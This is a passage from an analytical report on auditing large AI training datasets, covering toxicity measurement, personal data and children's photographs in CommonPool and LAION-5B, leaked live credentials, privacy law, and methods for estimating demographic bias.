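*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compares a toxicity classifier with a word-based method across ten corpora. In C4, the classifier flagged 5.75% of documents and the word-based method 0.01%. C4's makers had already used a public list of "bad" words to delete pages, so another word search finds almost nothing, and an auditor who relied on one would wrongly conclude that C4 was clean. In peS2o, a collection of academic papers, the word-based method flagged 17% of documents, its highest rate in any of the corpora, while the classifier flagged under 10%. Medical and biological vocabulary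 is a likely cause of the higher word-based rate. For LAION-2B-en, the two methods gave 0.89% and 1.09%, both well above the Hate Content Rate of 0.344% for the same dataset.

Developers' own figures are just as hard to compare. Meta reports in *Llama 2* (2023) that about 0.2% of its training documents scored 0.5 or higher on a version of the classifier HateBERT. When Mendu and colleagues tried HateBERT without retraining it for their task, it found only 29% of the pages that their GPT-4 method had labelled toxic. Meta had adapted its version differently, so that result may not apply to it, but a low rate can mean either that the data is clean or that the classifier misses much of the toxic content.

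Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, searched Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, for extremist speech, using several definitions from official documents and academic research. Software extracted candidates and experts verified them. They estimate that Dolma probably includes at least hundreds of thousands of extremist or hateful documents, some of which call directly for violence. The estimate is a minimum because the experts could confirm only what the software had found. If there were 300,000 such documents of 1,000 tokens each, they would make up only 0.01% of Dolma.

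### Searching a whole corpus

A sample can easily miss material that is concentrated on a few sites. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes a way to search all the text with Elasticsearch, a search engine that records which documents contain each word, so that a query does not have to reread the whole corpus. By August 2025, the researchers had indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from a version of FineWeb-2 that the SwissAI project had filtered for training its own language model. In the German index, exact-phrase searches took less than a tenth of a second on average, and searches that allowed for misspellings took about 3.5 seconds.

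The team searched the index for lists of slurs and insults but did not calculate what share of the corpus was harmful, and that share can't be calculated from their hit counts. The German phrase searches returned about 7,600 documents each on average, but Elasticsearch normally stops counting at 10,000, so the most common terms may have matched many more.

The top results also show that a page can match a search for hateful language without being hateful. Results for a German phrase meaning roughly "shut your face" included a joke encyclopedia, a translation page and a band's coffee mug. The team also searched part of a more loosely filtered version of FineWeb-Edu for "transtrender", an insult that questions whether someone is really transgender. Two of the top five results were an article urging people to stop using the word and the website of an investment firm called Transtrend. A search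 for "vaccines cause autism" found pages that argued for the claim and pages that debunked it.

The index works much better for narrower questions, such as whether a particular text or website is in the corpus. It shows the words around each match, so a person can judge the context. So far the tool mainly helps SwissAI's developers, but its makers intend outside auditors to use it too.

### News, health pages and slang

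The main objection to all these tools is that they flag people who are not being hateful or obscene. A journalist may quote a slur, a nurse may explain self-harm, and members of a group may use a former insult for themselves. Dialect can also cause errors. Birhane and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers trained on standard hate-speech collections flagged tweets in African American English as abusive substantially more often. These errors can also affect models if developers use the same tools to filter training data. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, describes how a slang term would disappear from the training data if a filter kept mistaking it for abuse, and the resulting model would handle the term badly.

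*Dolma* (2024) tested its own toxicity filter for this kind of bias by comparing how often the filter flagged Reddit comments in different national varieties of English, at several thresholds. The comparison assumes that people in each country's forums were equally rude, because otherwise a higher rate could reflect the comments rather than the filter.

The "topical" category that Mendu and colleagues introduced answers the objection most directly, but it works better for sexual content than for hate and violence. They tested their method on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. For sexual content, 89% of its toxic labels were right and it found 87% of the toxic pages. For hate and violence, the figures were 73% and 61%. The team attributes these lower figures to pages that report someone else's hateful statement without endorsing it. Audits can therefore measure pornography in text fairly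 well, but hate speech only roughly.

Builders of new datasets have responded to false alarms in opposite ways. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, attaches warnings to pages from a blocklist of 3.5 million adult sites but doesn't delete them, because the list contains mistakes. *MONET* (2026), an image collection that draws on LAION-2B-en, deletes an image if any one of three detectors flags it. Both choices make sense, because languages with little text online have few pages to lose, and MONET still had 118.6 million images after its safety filters had removed 2.1% of the pool.

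## Finding personal documents, children's photographs and live passwords

Passports and credit cards are much easier to recognise than hateful captions, but they are hard to find among billions of images. Software can suggest candidates, but a person usually has to look at them. Auditors of personal data have therefore examined small parts of each dataset and mostly report minimum figures. Passwords are an exception, because a program can test whether one works.

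### How the CommonPool audit worked

Hong and colleagues did the most detailed privacy audit of an open image dataset. In April 2025 they downloaded the small version of CommonPool, which holds 12.8 million image-text pairs picked at random from the full 12.8 billion. They kept the default settings, as an ordinary user would. About 21% of the links no longer produced an image.

Personal details can appear in a caption or in the picture itself, as in a photograph of a letter. The team therefore used optical character recognition to extract text from the images. They first tested four free programs on 100 images they had transcribed by hand. The best one found 68% of the words, and 57% of the words it produced were correct.

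They then ran Presidio, a Microsoft program that searches text for names and for patterns such as card numbers. It flagged about 4,100 government identity numbers in the captions and 2,800 in the text from the images, but many of these were random strings of digits or letters. The researchers therefore treated Presidio's results as a list of things to check, added their own keyword searches, and counted only what a person had confirmed.

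Manual inspection removes most false positives but doesn't catch false negatives. If the software misread a passport and the caption did not mention one, nobody on the team would have looked at it. The team also searched mainly in English, so it probably missed many documents in other languages.

### Identity documents and children's details

The team confirmed images of credit cards with the holder's full name and security code, American driver's licences and social security numbers, and passports from several countries. They also found birth certificates, mostly of celebrities. They give no total for identity documents, so their findings can't be used to estimate how many the whole dataset contains.

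Auditors traced one social security number, on a military document, to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool had picked up the image from a different site, so the copy would have remained even if the owner had deleted the original post.

Another 142 samples linked a full name to a religion, race or sexual orientation. Many of these samples described celebrities or came from news articles. People interviewed for an article had probably agreed to appear in it, but not to help train an AI model.

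A keyword search also found children's birth certificates, a child's passport, and a picture of a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Searching by website worked less well. Nearly 13,000 images came from sites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as safe for children, but most of those the team examined showed toys or cartoons, and a third came from a forum for radio-controlled models. Sites certified as complying with the American children's privacy law supplied 315 images, of which 14 showed a child's face.

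Some personal information was in the image files themselves. Cameras often record where and when a picture was taken, and CommonPool's download software saves this information. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag. The researchers re-examined 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. If that rate holds, about 29,000 images in the sample and 29 million in all of CommonPool have exact coordinates. About 6% of the images with exact coordinates also contained a full name, though it may often have been the photographer's.

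### From 168 résumés to an estimate for the whole dataset

To count résumés, the researchers searched the text from the images for terms such as "resume" and "cover letter", which gave 3,634 images they could download. After they removed everything illegible, obviously fake or not a résumé, 805 were left. They then looked for each person online and kept the 168 résumés for which a public profile or news item matched the name and at least three other details, such as a job title or graduation year.

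The sample is one-thousandth of CommonPool, so the best estimate for the whole is 168,000. When the thing being counted is this rare, the standard error of the count is roughly its square root, and √168 is about 13. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 143 to 193. The team used a wider interval because they were making several estimates at once and wanted to be 95% confident in all of them together. Their range works out at about 2.5 standard errors:

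168 ± 2.5 × 13 ≈ 136 to 200, or 136,000 to 200,000 in the full dataset.

The published figure of "at least 136,000" is therefore the bottom of the range, but readers can easily mistake it for the best estimate. For example, UW Law's *Focus on Faculty*, a notice from the university where one of the researchers teaches law, refers to "an estimated 136,000 résumé images".

The interval covers only sampling error, and the definition of a résumé affects the estimate much more. Counting all 805 résumés, instead of only those matched to an online profile, would give an estimate of 805,000. A search of the captions also produced about 14,000 further matches, too many for the team to check. But 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so there may be somewhat fewer people than images.

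Of the 168 résumés, 112 included a physical address. Some listed a passport or driver's licence number, a disability or a criminal record. Some also contained other people's details, such as a referee's phone number or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The most common sources were image servers belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare, so in many cases the applicant may not have uploaded that copy.

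### Faces that the blurring tool missed

The face blurring in CommonPool relies on SCRFD, a free detector that the dataset's makers ran over every image. They published the position of each face it found. In their own test, SCRFD did worse than Rekognition, Amazon's commercial detector. Hong and colleagues think it plausible that the makers chose SCRFD because it was fast and cost nothing.

Hong and colleagues used Rekognition to look for faces that SCRFD had missed. In a random sample of 100,000 images, they found 1,445 in which Rekognition reported at least one face and SCRFD reported none. They checked these by hand and found real human faces in 854 and drawings or cartoons in 357. The other 234 were false alarms. At that rate, 12.8 billion images would include about 109 million with real faces that SCRFD missed, with a published range of 100 to 119 million.

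The true number is probably higher. The audit could not count faces that both detectors missed, and it left out roughly 1,500 images in which SCRFD had found some of the faces but apparently not all of them. But most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 pixels (about 20 by 20), so many of those people would be hard to identify from the face alone.

Even so, 48 of the 854 images showed a child who was clearly under 13. That suggests CommonPool contains about 6 million such images, or between 4 and 8 million allowing for sampling error. A name appeared in the image or caption in 52 of the 854 cases. Better face detection would not fix this, because blurring a face does not remove the name.

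The published face positions can also do harm, because anyone who switches off the blurring can use them to cut out the faces. CommonPool's makers found that models trained on blurred images performed about as well as those trained on the originals, so blurring many more faces probably would have reduced performance only slightly.

### Children's photographs in LAION-5B

Human Rights Watch, an international campaigning organisation, looked for photographs of children in LAION-5B and tried to establish who the children were and where the pictures had come from. In June 2024 it announced that it had found 170 photographs of Brazilian children (Human Rights Watch, 2024). A month later it reported another 190 of Australian children (Human Rights Watch, *Australia*, 2024).

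Each time, the organisation had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 images. It called its totals a likely undercount, and they surely are, but nobody can use them to estimate how many such photographs LAION-5B contains. If the images reviewed in the Brazilian search had been a random sample, finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children among them would imply that the dataset contains at least 170 million, which is hard to believe. The organisation does not explain how it selected the images, but it presumably searched for ones likely to show children from the country in question.

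The findings show how much a single entry can reveal. In one photograph, a two-year-old girl in Brazil touches her newborn sister's fingers. The caption and information embedded in the file gave both girls' names and the hospital's exact location. Another photograph showed two boys, aged three and four, in front of a mural. Its caption gave their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. Human Rights Watch could not find information about them anywhere else on the internet.

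Many of the photographs came from family blogs, schools or photographers hired by parents, and did not seem to appear in ordinary web searches. One was a still from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The video's creator had marked it "unlisted", which keeps a video out of YouTube's search results but lets anyone with the link watch it. Some families had evidently relied on their pictures being hard for strangers to find, and a crawler that collects web addresses removes much of that protection.

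LAION confirmed that the photographs were in its dataset and promised to remove them. It also said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking such pictures off the internet, and that this was the most effective protection against misuse. Deleting a row from LAION's table does leave the photograph online for the next crawler, but a parent can't act on this advice without knowing that a dataset includes the picture. Taking the picture down also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

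In earlier experiments cited by Hong and colleagues, researchers got Stable Diffusion, a model trained on LAION-5B, to produce nearly identical copies of some training images. LAION's denial that models trained on the dataset could reproduce personal data word for word or pixel for pixel is therefore too strong as a general claim. However, the experiments do not show that a model memorised any of the children's photographs.

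Human Rights Watch also argued that the photographs help models produce realistic fake images of Brazilian and Australian children. That is plausible, but the organisation did not test it. It mentioned about 50 girls in Melbourne who reported that someone had used AI to turn their pictures into sexual images. Those pictures came from the girls' social media profiles, and whoever made the fakes would not have needed them to be in any training dataset.

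By September 2024 the total had grown to 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed that LAION had left the reported photographs out of the new version of the dataset. Many more such photographs are almost certainly still in LAION-5B, because the search covered very little of it.

### Passwords and keys that still work

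Programmers often leave passwords and access keys in code they publish. Truffle Security, an American firm, makes TruffleHog, a program that finds such credentials and tries each one with the service that issued it. If the login succeeds, the credential is "live". This test makes false positives very rare, so nobody has to check the results by hand.

The firm sells this kind of scanning and so benefits from alarming numbers. But TruffleHog is open source and the datasets are public, so other people could check the results. The firm has published three large scans of AI training data:

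| Collection | Published | Amount scanned | Live credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, December 2024 | February 2025 | 2.67 billion pages | 11,908 |
| Public datasets on Hugging Face | 2026 | 187 million files | 221,303 |
| The Stack v3, a collection of code | September 2026 | 58 billion files | 543,699 |

The Hugging Face scan covered every public dataset on the site, whether or not it came from a web crawl. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the 221,303 credentials were in 6,003 datasets. The credentials included 8,557 keys to Google Cloud projects and 223 GitHub tokens that would let a stranger change the owner's code. One key belonging to a Brazilian lending company leaked because somebody pasted code into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in a published collection of chats, which other people copied about 18 times.

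The scan found 8,594 working database logins, but many of the databases seemed to be tutorials and hobby projects, and the typical MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes. But Ayrey says one credential gave access to personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or about 300 million people, and promises details in a later article. The firm says it looked only at metadata such as size, and did not read the contents of databases or download files.

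The scan of Common Crawl is the closest to the datasets in this report. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, found live credentials on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in 1,000. The pages far outnumber the credentials because websites reuse the same credentials. One key for a service that rates neighbourhood walkability appeared 57,029 times.

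The title overstates the evidence, because Leon scanned the raw crawl, not the text that the Chinese company DeepSeek selected from it. Many of the credentials were in the code behind the pages, which programs like the one used for FineWeb are designed to remove, so a filtered text corpus probably contains far fewer of them.

Some live keys are also not secret. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) explains that Google's map keys are meant to appear on web pages, but have the same format as keys that let the holder run up charges on Google's AI models. Still, the totals leave out credentials that their owners cancelled before the scan, some of which must have worked when the dataset was published.

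Unlike most leaked personal data, a leaked key can be made useless everywhere. Once the issuing service cancels it, no copy works, including those inside trained models. Leon helped companies cancel or replace several thousand, but owners often do nothing. Half of the live credentials in The Stack v3 had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009. Hugging Face has added TruffleHog to its automatic checks, according to Truffle Security, but a detected key still works until it is cancelled.

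### The reply that the material was already public

Developers can answer that all of this was already on the open web, so a dataset of links to it exposes nothing new. When one person found their own medical records in LAION-5B, one of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, because LAION was not hosting any of them.

Hong and colleagues reply that information can be publicly accessible but unlikely to be found. Privacy scholars use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people get when information about them is scattered and hard to find. A dataset gathers that information in one place and makes it searchable. People also publish things for a particular purpose. A job seeker posts a résumé for employers to read, and many of the résumés in CommonPool went online before today's image generators and chatbots existed.

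The researchers' legal argument is strong in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, with no general exception for public material, and a developer needs a legal basis for using such information. Since nobody asked the people in CommonPool for consent, the most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires weighing the developer's interests against those people's rights and what they could reasonably have expected.

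The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive information, such as details of a person's health or religion. One exception applies when people have "manifestly" made the information public themselves. This would not cover a news report about a sick child, because the child did not publish it. Another exception allows some scientific research, with safeguards, which might cover a university but probably not a company training a commercial product.

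American law restricts developers less. California's privacy law excludes "publicly available" information, including anything a business has a reasonable basis to believe the person lawfully made public, unless the person had restricted the information to a specific audience. Oregon's law has a similar exclusion. The California law also covers only for-profit businesses above a certain size, so it probably would not apply to the academics who built CommonPool, but it could apply to a large company that trains on the dataset.

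Hong and colleagues argue that a crawler can never supply the "reasonable basis", because it collects pages without identifying who posted them or for whom. They point to one site that supplied about 0.4% of CommonPool (some 50 million images) and now requires visitors to log in. Nobody can tell whether it did when CommonPool's makers collected the images.

This is the researchers' own reading of the statutes, and a company could contest it. Their résumé count gives the company some support, because they counted a résumé only if it matched a public profile or news item. The 168 people are therefore among those most likely to have chosen to put their careers online. The researchers' argument is much stronger for the referees, relatives and children named in those résumés, who had probably not made their own details public. The researchers also want legislators to exclude indiscriminately scraped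 data and children's data from the "publicly available" exception, which suggests that the current wording does not clearly exclude them.

Human Rights Watch researcher Hye Jung Han told Fortune (2024) that Brazilian law requires a guardian's consent before anyone processes a child's personal data. Her organisation still considers the law inadequate and wants Brazil to ban the scraping of children's data into AI systems.

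Legal rights are also hard to use against a dataset of this size. Europeans can ask a company to delete their data, but they would first have to know that the company had it, and the company would have to find one person among billions of images. They would also have to send a separate request to every other developer with a copy. A policy brief from Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, concludes that the GDPR is "fundamentally incompatible" with how developers build large models. It also concludes that neither the European Union nor the United States has passed comprehensive rules that could change what developers do.

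## Counting who appears in the pictures and how they are described

A model can learn stereotypes from a web-crawled dataset even though most of its pictures of people are harmless individually. If most pictures captioned "engineer" show men, for example, the model may learn to draw engineers as men. To look for such patterns, auditors have to sort the people by gender, race or age, which captions often leave out. Two teams have done this for LAION's datasets with software that guesses from appearance. Researchers call these labels perceived attributes because they record how someone looks to an observer, which may differ from how that person would describe themselves.

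### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues tried to label everyone in LAION-400M. Their 199.9 million usable bounding boxes around people came from 107.5 million images, about 29% of those they had recovered. They knew of no suitable data for training a classifier to recognise when a picture shows too little to judge, so they made their own.

To label gender, the team used three AI models that can answer questions about images. The models sorted three million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". The team then trained and tested a smaller, faster classifier on 100,000 of these boxes, and it was right on 97% of the test boxes. This overstates its accuracy across all three million, because nearly all of the 100,000 were boxes on which the three models agreed. Those boxes were easier to classify, and they made up only about 73% of the three million. On two outside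 collections with human labels, the classifier scored 95% and 90%.

Race was harder to label. The team searched the captions for country names and words for ethnic groups, and sampled a million boxes for each of seven categories. They kept a box only if all three models assigned it the category that the caption suggested. They kept 33.5% of the boxes from the "Black" search and 2.7% of those from the "Latino" search. This method excluded, for example, any Peruvian whom one of the models labelled White, so the classifier was trained mainly on people who fit a common idea of how their group looks. It labelled about 87% of its test boxes correctly.

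Two people then labelled 648 images as a check. On race, the classifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.638 compared with 0.654). Both the classifier and the people had trouble telling White, Latino and Middle Eastern faces apart, and East Asian from Southeast Asian ones. A better classifier would not solve this, because the human labels are inconsistent too. On gender, the classifier and the people never confused men with women, but the classifier sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the people answered "unclear".

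### Who is in LAION-400M

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, so men make up roughly 55% of the people with a clear gender label. White people are the largest racial group, at about 28% of boxes, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. Race is unclear in more than half of the boxes, so White people make up at least 56% of those with a clear race label.

The boxes marked "unclear" could have a different racial mix from the rest. In the team's tests, the classifier marked White people "unclear" more often than others, which suggests that their true share is even higher. But across the whole dataset, its scores for "Black" and "unclear" tended to rise together, so it may also be missing many Black people. Some of the pictures are probably too small to classify. The team chose its 30-pixel minimum by testing how well software could judge gender, and judging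 race may take more detail.

The captions are also geographically imbalanced. France is mentioned in 1.71 million of them and India in 1.59 million, although India has about twenty times as many people. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia are also mentioned rarely relative to their populations, which is unsurprising in a dataset of mostly English captions. China is mentioned most often, in 1.78 million captions, but fewer than a quarter of the images with those captions show a person, and some of the captions may refer to china plates rather than the country.

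### Who appears with crime words

Girrbach and colleagues next searched the captions for 63 words connected with crime. They left out images with unclear or mixed labels and calculated how much each group's share changed:

relative change = (share among images with crime words − share in the whole dataset) / share in the whole dataset

A value of +100% means that the group's share doubled, and −50% means that it halved.

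| Group | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Percentage increases are hard to compare between large and small groups. If men start at 55%, their share can rise by at most 82%, which would bring it to 100%. A rise of 57% takes them to about 86%. A group that starts at 2% could grow up to fiftyfold, so the tripling of the Middle Eastern figure may involve far fewer pictures than the 57% rise for men.

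The measure shows who appears alongside crime words, whether or not the caption describes them as criminals. The list includes "terrorist" and "thug", but also "battery", "warrant" and "assault", so a caption about a phone battery or an assault rifle would count. A caption containing "terrorist" may describe a victim or a soldier. The researchers note that pictures of Middle Eastern-looking people often show armed conflict. A model could learn the association with crime words whatever its cause, but comparing news photographs only with other news photographs would help show whether captions describe the groups differently or whether Middle Eastern people mostly enter the dataset through war reporting.

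The classifier may also have inflated the Middle Eastern figure. It learned that category partly from pictures whose captions named countries such as Iraq and Syria. If it learned to associate uniforms or rubble with the label, it would apply the label too often in scenes where crime words are common. The human check might not reveal this, because people can rely on the same clues.

Other measures give different results on which gender fares worse. Among captions with any emotional tone, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. But when the team calculated Birhane and colleagues' Hate Content Rate, it was higher for images of women. This is partly because the underlying tool focuses on hatred of women and immigrants, and many of its high scores went to sexual captions.

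The team also had an AI model describe each person and used other software to find topics that were unusually common for each group. The score for a group *i* and a topic *t* is the pointwise mutual information, log[P(*i*, *t*) / (P(*i*) P(*t*))], which is above zero when the two occur together more often than expected by chance. Weapons and the military scored highly for Middle Eastern men, markets and vegetables for Southeast Asian women, and pregnancy and flowers for White women. Some results are plainly errors, such as the top two topics for Black women, "curriculum" and "curling", the second presumably because the descriptions mention curly hair. Because of these errors, and because rare topics can also score highly, the lists are more useful for deciding what to check next than as findings.

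### Predicting a model's bias from its data

Girrbach and colleagues used the full set of labels to test how closely gender bias in models follows the training data. They started with 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions that contained it, kept the images that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women.

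They then measured how far each word leans male or female in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, by comparing CLIP's numbers for the word with its numbers for pictures of women and pictures of men:

bias = (average similarity to women − average similarity to men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

For Stable Diffusion, they requested "A picture of a sailor", and so on, aiming for 100 usable images per word, and counted the women.

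Finally, they fitted a straight line that predicts each word's bias in the model from the women's share in the data. R² measures how well the line fits. It is 0 if the line does no better than guessing the average for every word and 1 if it predicts every word exactly. For CLIP, R² was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which pictures represented men and women. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.63 and 0.64. Using curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only 0.01 to 0.03. The results were weaker with a second word list that includes many adjectives. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions pair these words with people who are not White.

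The fit predicts fairly well which words a model will treat as more male or more female than others. It is a poor measure of the overall level of bias, because a straight line would fit just as well if a model shifted every word toward men by the same amount. Stable Diffusion may do something similar, since it produced mostly men for many words that appear mostly with women in the data.

The result therefore doesn't show that 60 to 70% of the bias comes from the data, though the wording could suggest that it does. In the paper, Girrbach and colleagues describe a line that "predicts" the bias, but in the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they write that co-occurrence "linearly explained" it.

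The correlation also does not establish what causes the bias. A CLIP model trained only on LAION-400M must have learned its associations from that dataset, but perhaps not from the pairings the team counted. Captions with "nurse" also tend to contain other words associated with women. If a developer balanced only the pictures captioned "nurse", the model might still learn the link between nurses and women from the rest of the data.

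The case is weaker for Stable Diffusion. Its developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, so the team was predicting its behaviour from a similar but different dataset. It also reads prompts with a component from OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is secret. One of the AI models that helped label LAION-400M also judged the gender of the people in the generated images, so any errors common to both steps could raise the correlation.

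A model's design also affects its bias. *Data Matters Most* compared CLIP models and found that enlarging the part that processes the input reduced gender bias in models trained on OpenAI's data but increased it in those trained on LAION's. To find out what a particular imbalance in the data does, researchers have to change it and retrain the model.

### Whether models exaggerate the imbalance

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked whether Stable Diffusion makes gender imbalances larger than they are in its training data. For 62 occupations, they compared the percentage of women in the training images (*T*) with the percentage in generated images (*G*):

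amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

If women are 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the generated images, the distance from an even split grows from 25 to 40 percentage points, so amplification is 15 points.

The average across all occupations was 12.57 points when the team randomly picked 500 training examples per occupation from those whose captions named it. This average shrank as the team made the captions and prompts more alike.

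| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions with no gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 points |
| Prompts identical to the captions | 0.68 points |

People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. The captions state it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Pictures captioned "female mechanic" raise the share of women among mechanics in the data, but they may mostly teach the model what to draw when asked for a *female* mechanic. A prompt for a mechanic is more like the captions that leave gender out, and the pictures with those captions mostly show men. Girrbach and colleagues also included captions that state gender, so their comparison has the same problem.

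The low figure in the last row should not reassure users much, because people usually type short prompts and will still get pictures that are more lopsided than the training data. The average also leaves out occupations that went from mostly female in the data to mostly male in the generated images, or the reverse, even though these are important changes.

### Two tools that disagree

For *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million links from the cleaned 2024 version of LAION-5B, half from the English part and half from the part in other languages. Only 46% of the links still produced a picture. After discarding faces smaller than 48 by 48 pixels, the team had 79,902 left.

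The margin of error for a percentage from a random sample is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the proportion and *n* the sample size. It is largest when *p* is one half. The English part supplied 37,331 faces, which gives

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 37,331) ≈ 0.0051, or about half a percentage point.

The team estimated gender, race and age with two free programs, which produced very different results. FairFace classed 57% of the faces in the English part as male and 61% in the other part, while DeepFace put the figure above 70%. The gap between the two programs is at least nine percentage points, around eighteen times the margin of error. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error but not the gap.

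The programs' published error rates are too low to explain the gap. A tool that misclassifies the gender of 5% of faces can be off by at most five points in its estimate of the male share, and usually by less, because some mistakes cancel out. In published tests, DeepFace was wrong for about 2.6% of faces and FairFace for 6%. If they had done as well on LAION-5B, their estimates would have differed by at most about 8.6 points, so at least one of them must have done worse on these faces than in its test. If FairFace's 57% were right, for example, DeepFace could have reached 70% by misclassifying three in ten women as men.

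The figures for race are just as uncertain. Both programs labelled between 50% and 60% of the faces White. In its published test, FairFace correctly labelled 93.7% of White faces and 75.4% of all others. If it was equally accurate here and labelled 55% of the faces White, the true share would be 44% if it had labelled every misclassified non-White face White, and 59% if it had labelled none of them White. Among the smaller groups, FairFace found more Middle Eastern and fewer Asian faces than DeepFace did.

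The broad results are more reliable. In both programs' results, men outnumber women, White people are by far the largest group, and adults between 20 and 39 are very common. The people pictured in the part in other languages were a little older and more racially diverse, but also more often male. Girrbach and colleagues used a different classifier on LAION-400M and found majorities for the same groups. All three tools could share a bias, and the dead links could have changed the mix of pictures, but only large errors would reverse these results.

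### Which attributes occur together

A dataset can contain equal numbers of men and women, yet nearly all the people shown as angry can still be men. In *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (2023), the same three researchers call an imbalance between groups representational bias, and a link between a group and another attribute stereotypical bias. They measured such links in LAION-5B with Ducher's Z, a statistic that biologists introduced in 1994 in a study of blood pressure and heart rate in rats.

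Z compares how often two attributes occur together with how often they would by chance. The share expected by chance is the product of the attributes' separate shares.

- If the combination is more common than expected, Z = (observed − expected) / (largest possible − expected). The largest possible share is the smaller of the two separate shares.
- If it is less common than expected, Z = (observed − expected) / (expected − smallest possible). The smallest possible share is zero, or the sum of the two shares minus 1 if that is greater.

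Z therefore runs from −1, when the two attributes overlap as little as possible, to 1, when they overlap as much as possible. Suppose that half the faces are women's and a fifth belong to people in their twenties. By chance, 10% of the faces would belong to women in their twenties, and at most 20% could. An observed share of 13.5% would then give a Z of 3.5/10, or 0.35, which is the value the team found for women in their twenties.

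| Combination | Z, using FairFace | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Men and anger | 0.42 | 0.40 to 0.43 |
| Women and ages 20 to 29 | 0.35 | 0.34 to 0.35 |
| Women and happiness | 0.19 | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Women and Middle Eastern | −0.32 | −0.34 to −0.30 |

The last row means the sample has about a third fewer Middle Eastern women than expected. According to FairFace, women are more common than expected below age 30 and men are more common than expected above it. DeepFace shows the same pattern, with the change at 40. But DeepFace counted fewer Black women than expected, while FairFace counted slightly more.

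Dominguez-Catena and colleagues calculated the intervals by drawing 1,000 new samples from their own data and recalculating Z for each. They describe the narrow intervals as strong evidence that the biases are features of the dataset. But the method accounts only for sampling error, because every new sample contains the same labels with the same mistakes. The program that classified facial expressions was right on only 66.4% of the images in a standard test. If it mislabels men's neutral faces as angry more often than women's, the results will link men with anger even where the pictures don't. The age pattern is better supported, because it appears in the results from two programs.

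### Overrepresented compared with what

Calling a group overrepresented implies a view of what its share should be. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compare racial groups with equal shares, which they put at 16% for each of six categories. By that standard, White people's share is at least three times too large. But the standard depends on how many categories are used. FairFace separates East Asian from Southeast Asian faces, and the team merged the two to match DeepFace's categories. With seven categories, an equal share would have been about 14%.

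The world's population may seem a more natural standard for a model with users everywhere. No global census uses these racial categories, but the counts of country names suggest that LAION-400M would not match the world's population either. But a White share of 50 to 60% is close to that in the United States, where about 58% of people in the 2020 census were White and not Hispanic.

Auditors can also compare a dataset with the web it came from. If the two have the same mix of people, the dataset's makers did not create the imbalance, though a model will still learn it. Girrbach and colleagues ran their classifiers on CC12M, a smaller web dataset, and found a similar mix with somewhat more White people, which suggests that much of the imbalance comes from the web. LAION's selection may have added to it, since filters can widen gender gaps, but only a comparison with the unfiltered pictures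 would show by how much.

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined almost 1.4 million pictures and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and IMDb. The women looked younger than the men across jobs and social roles, although the US Census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. The young women and older men in LAION-5B fit this pattern, so the dataset probably inherited a distortion that was already online.

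The crime-word results use another baseline, each group's share of the dataset. Men commit most violent crime, so part of the 57% increase for men may reflect accurate reporting. Men might even be underrepresented compared with their share of convicted criminals. The 206% increase for Middle Eastern people probably has more to do with which events the news covers.

An imbalance in the training data may be unwelcome in a model even if it accurately reflects the world. A history of the US presidency needs pictures of men, but an employer advertising a job probably wants a mixture of men and women. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues accept that no mix is best for every purpose and that equal shares may not produce the fairest model.

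### Judging race and gender from appearance

Some people object to this whole way of counting. A picture cannot show how someone identifies, and a program that guesses will misgender some people. Both audits used only two genders, so their results have no category for non-binary people. The racial categories are also inconsistent, because "Black" and "White" refer to skin colour, "East Asian" to geography and "Hispanic" to ethnicity. Later researchers may treat such labels as facts once a program has applied them to millions of people.

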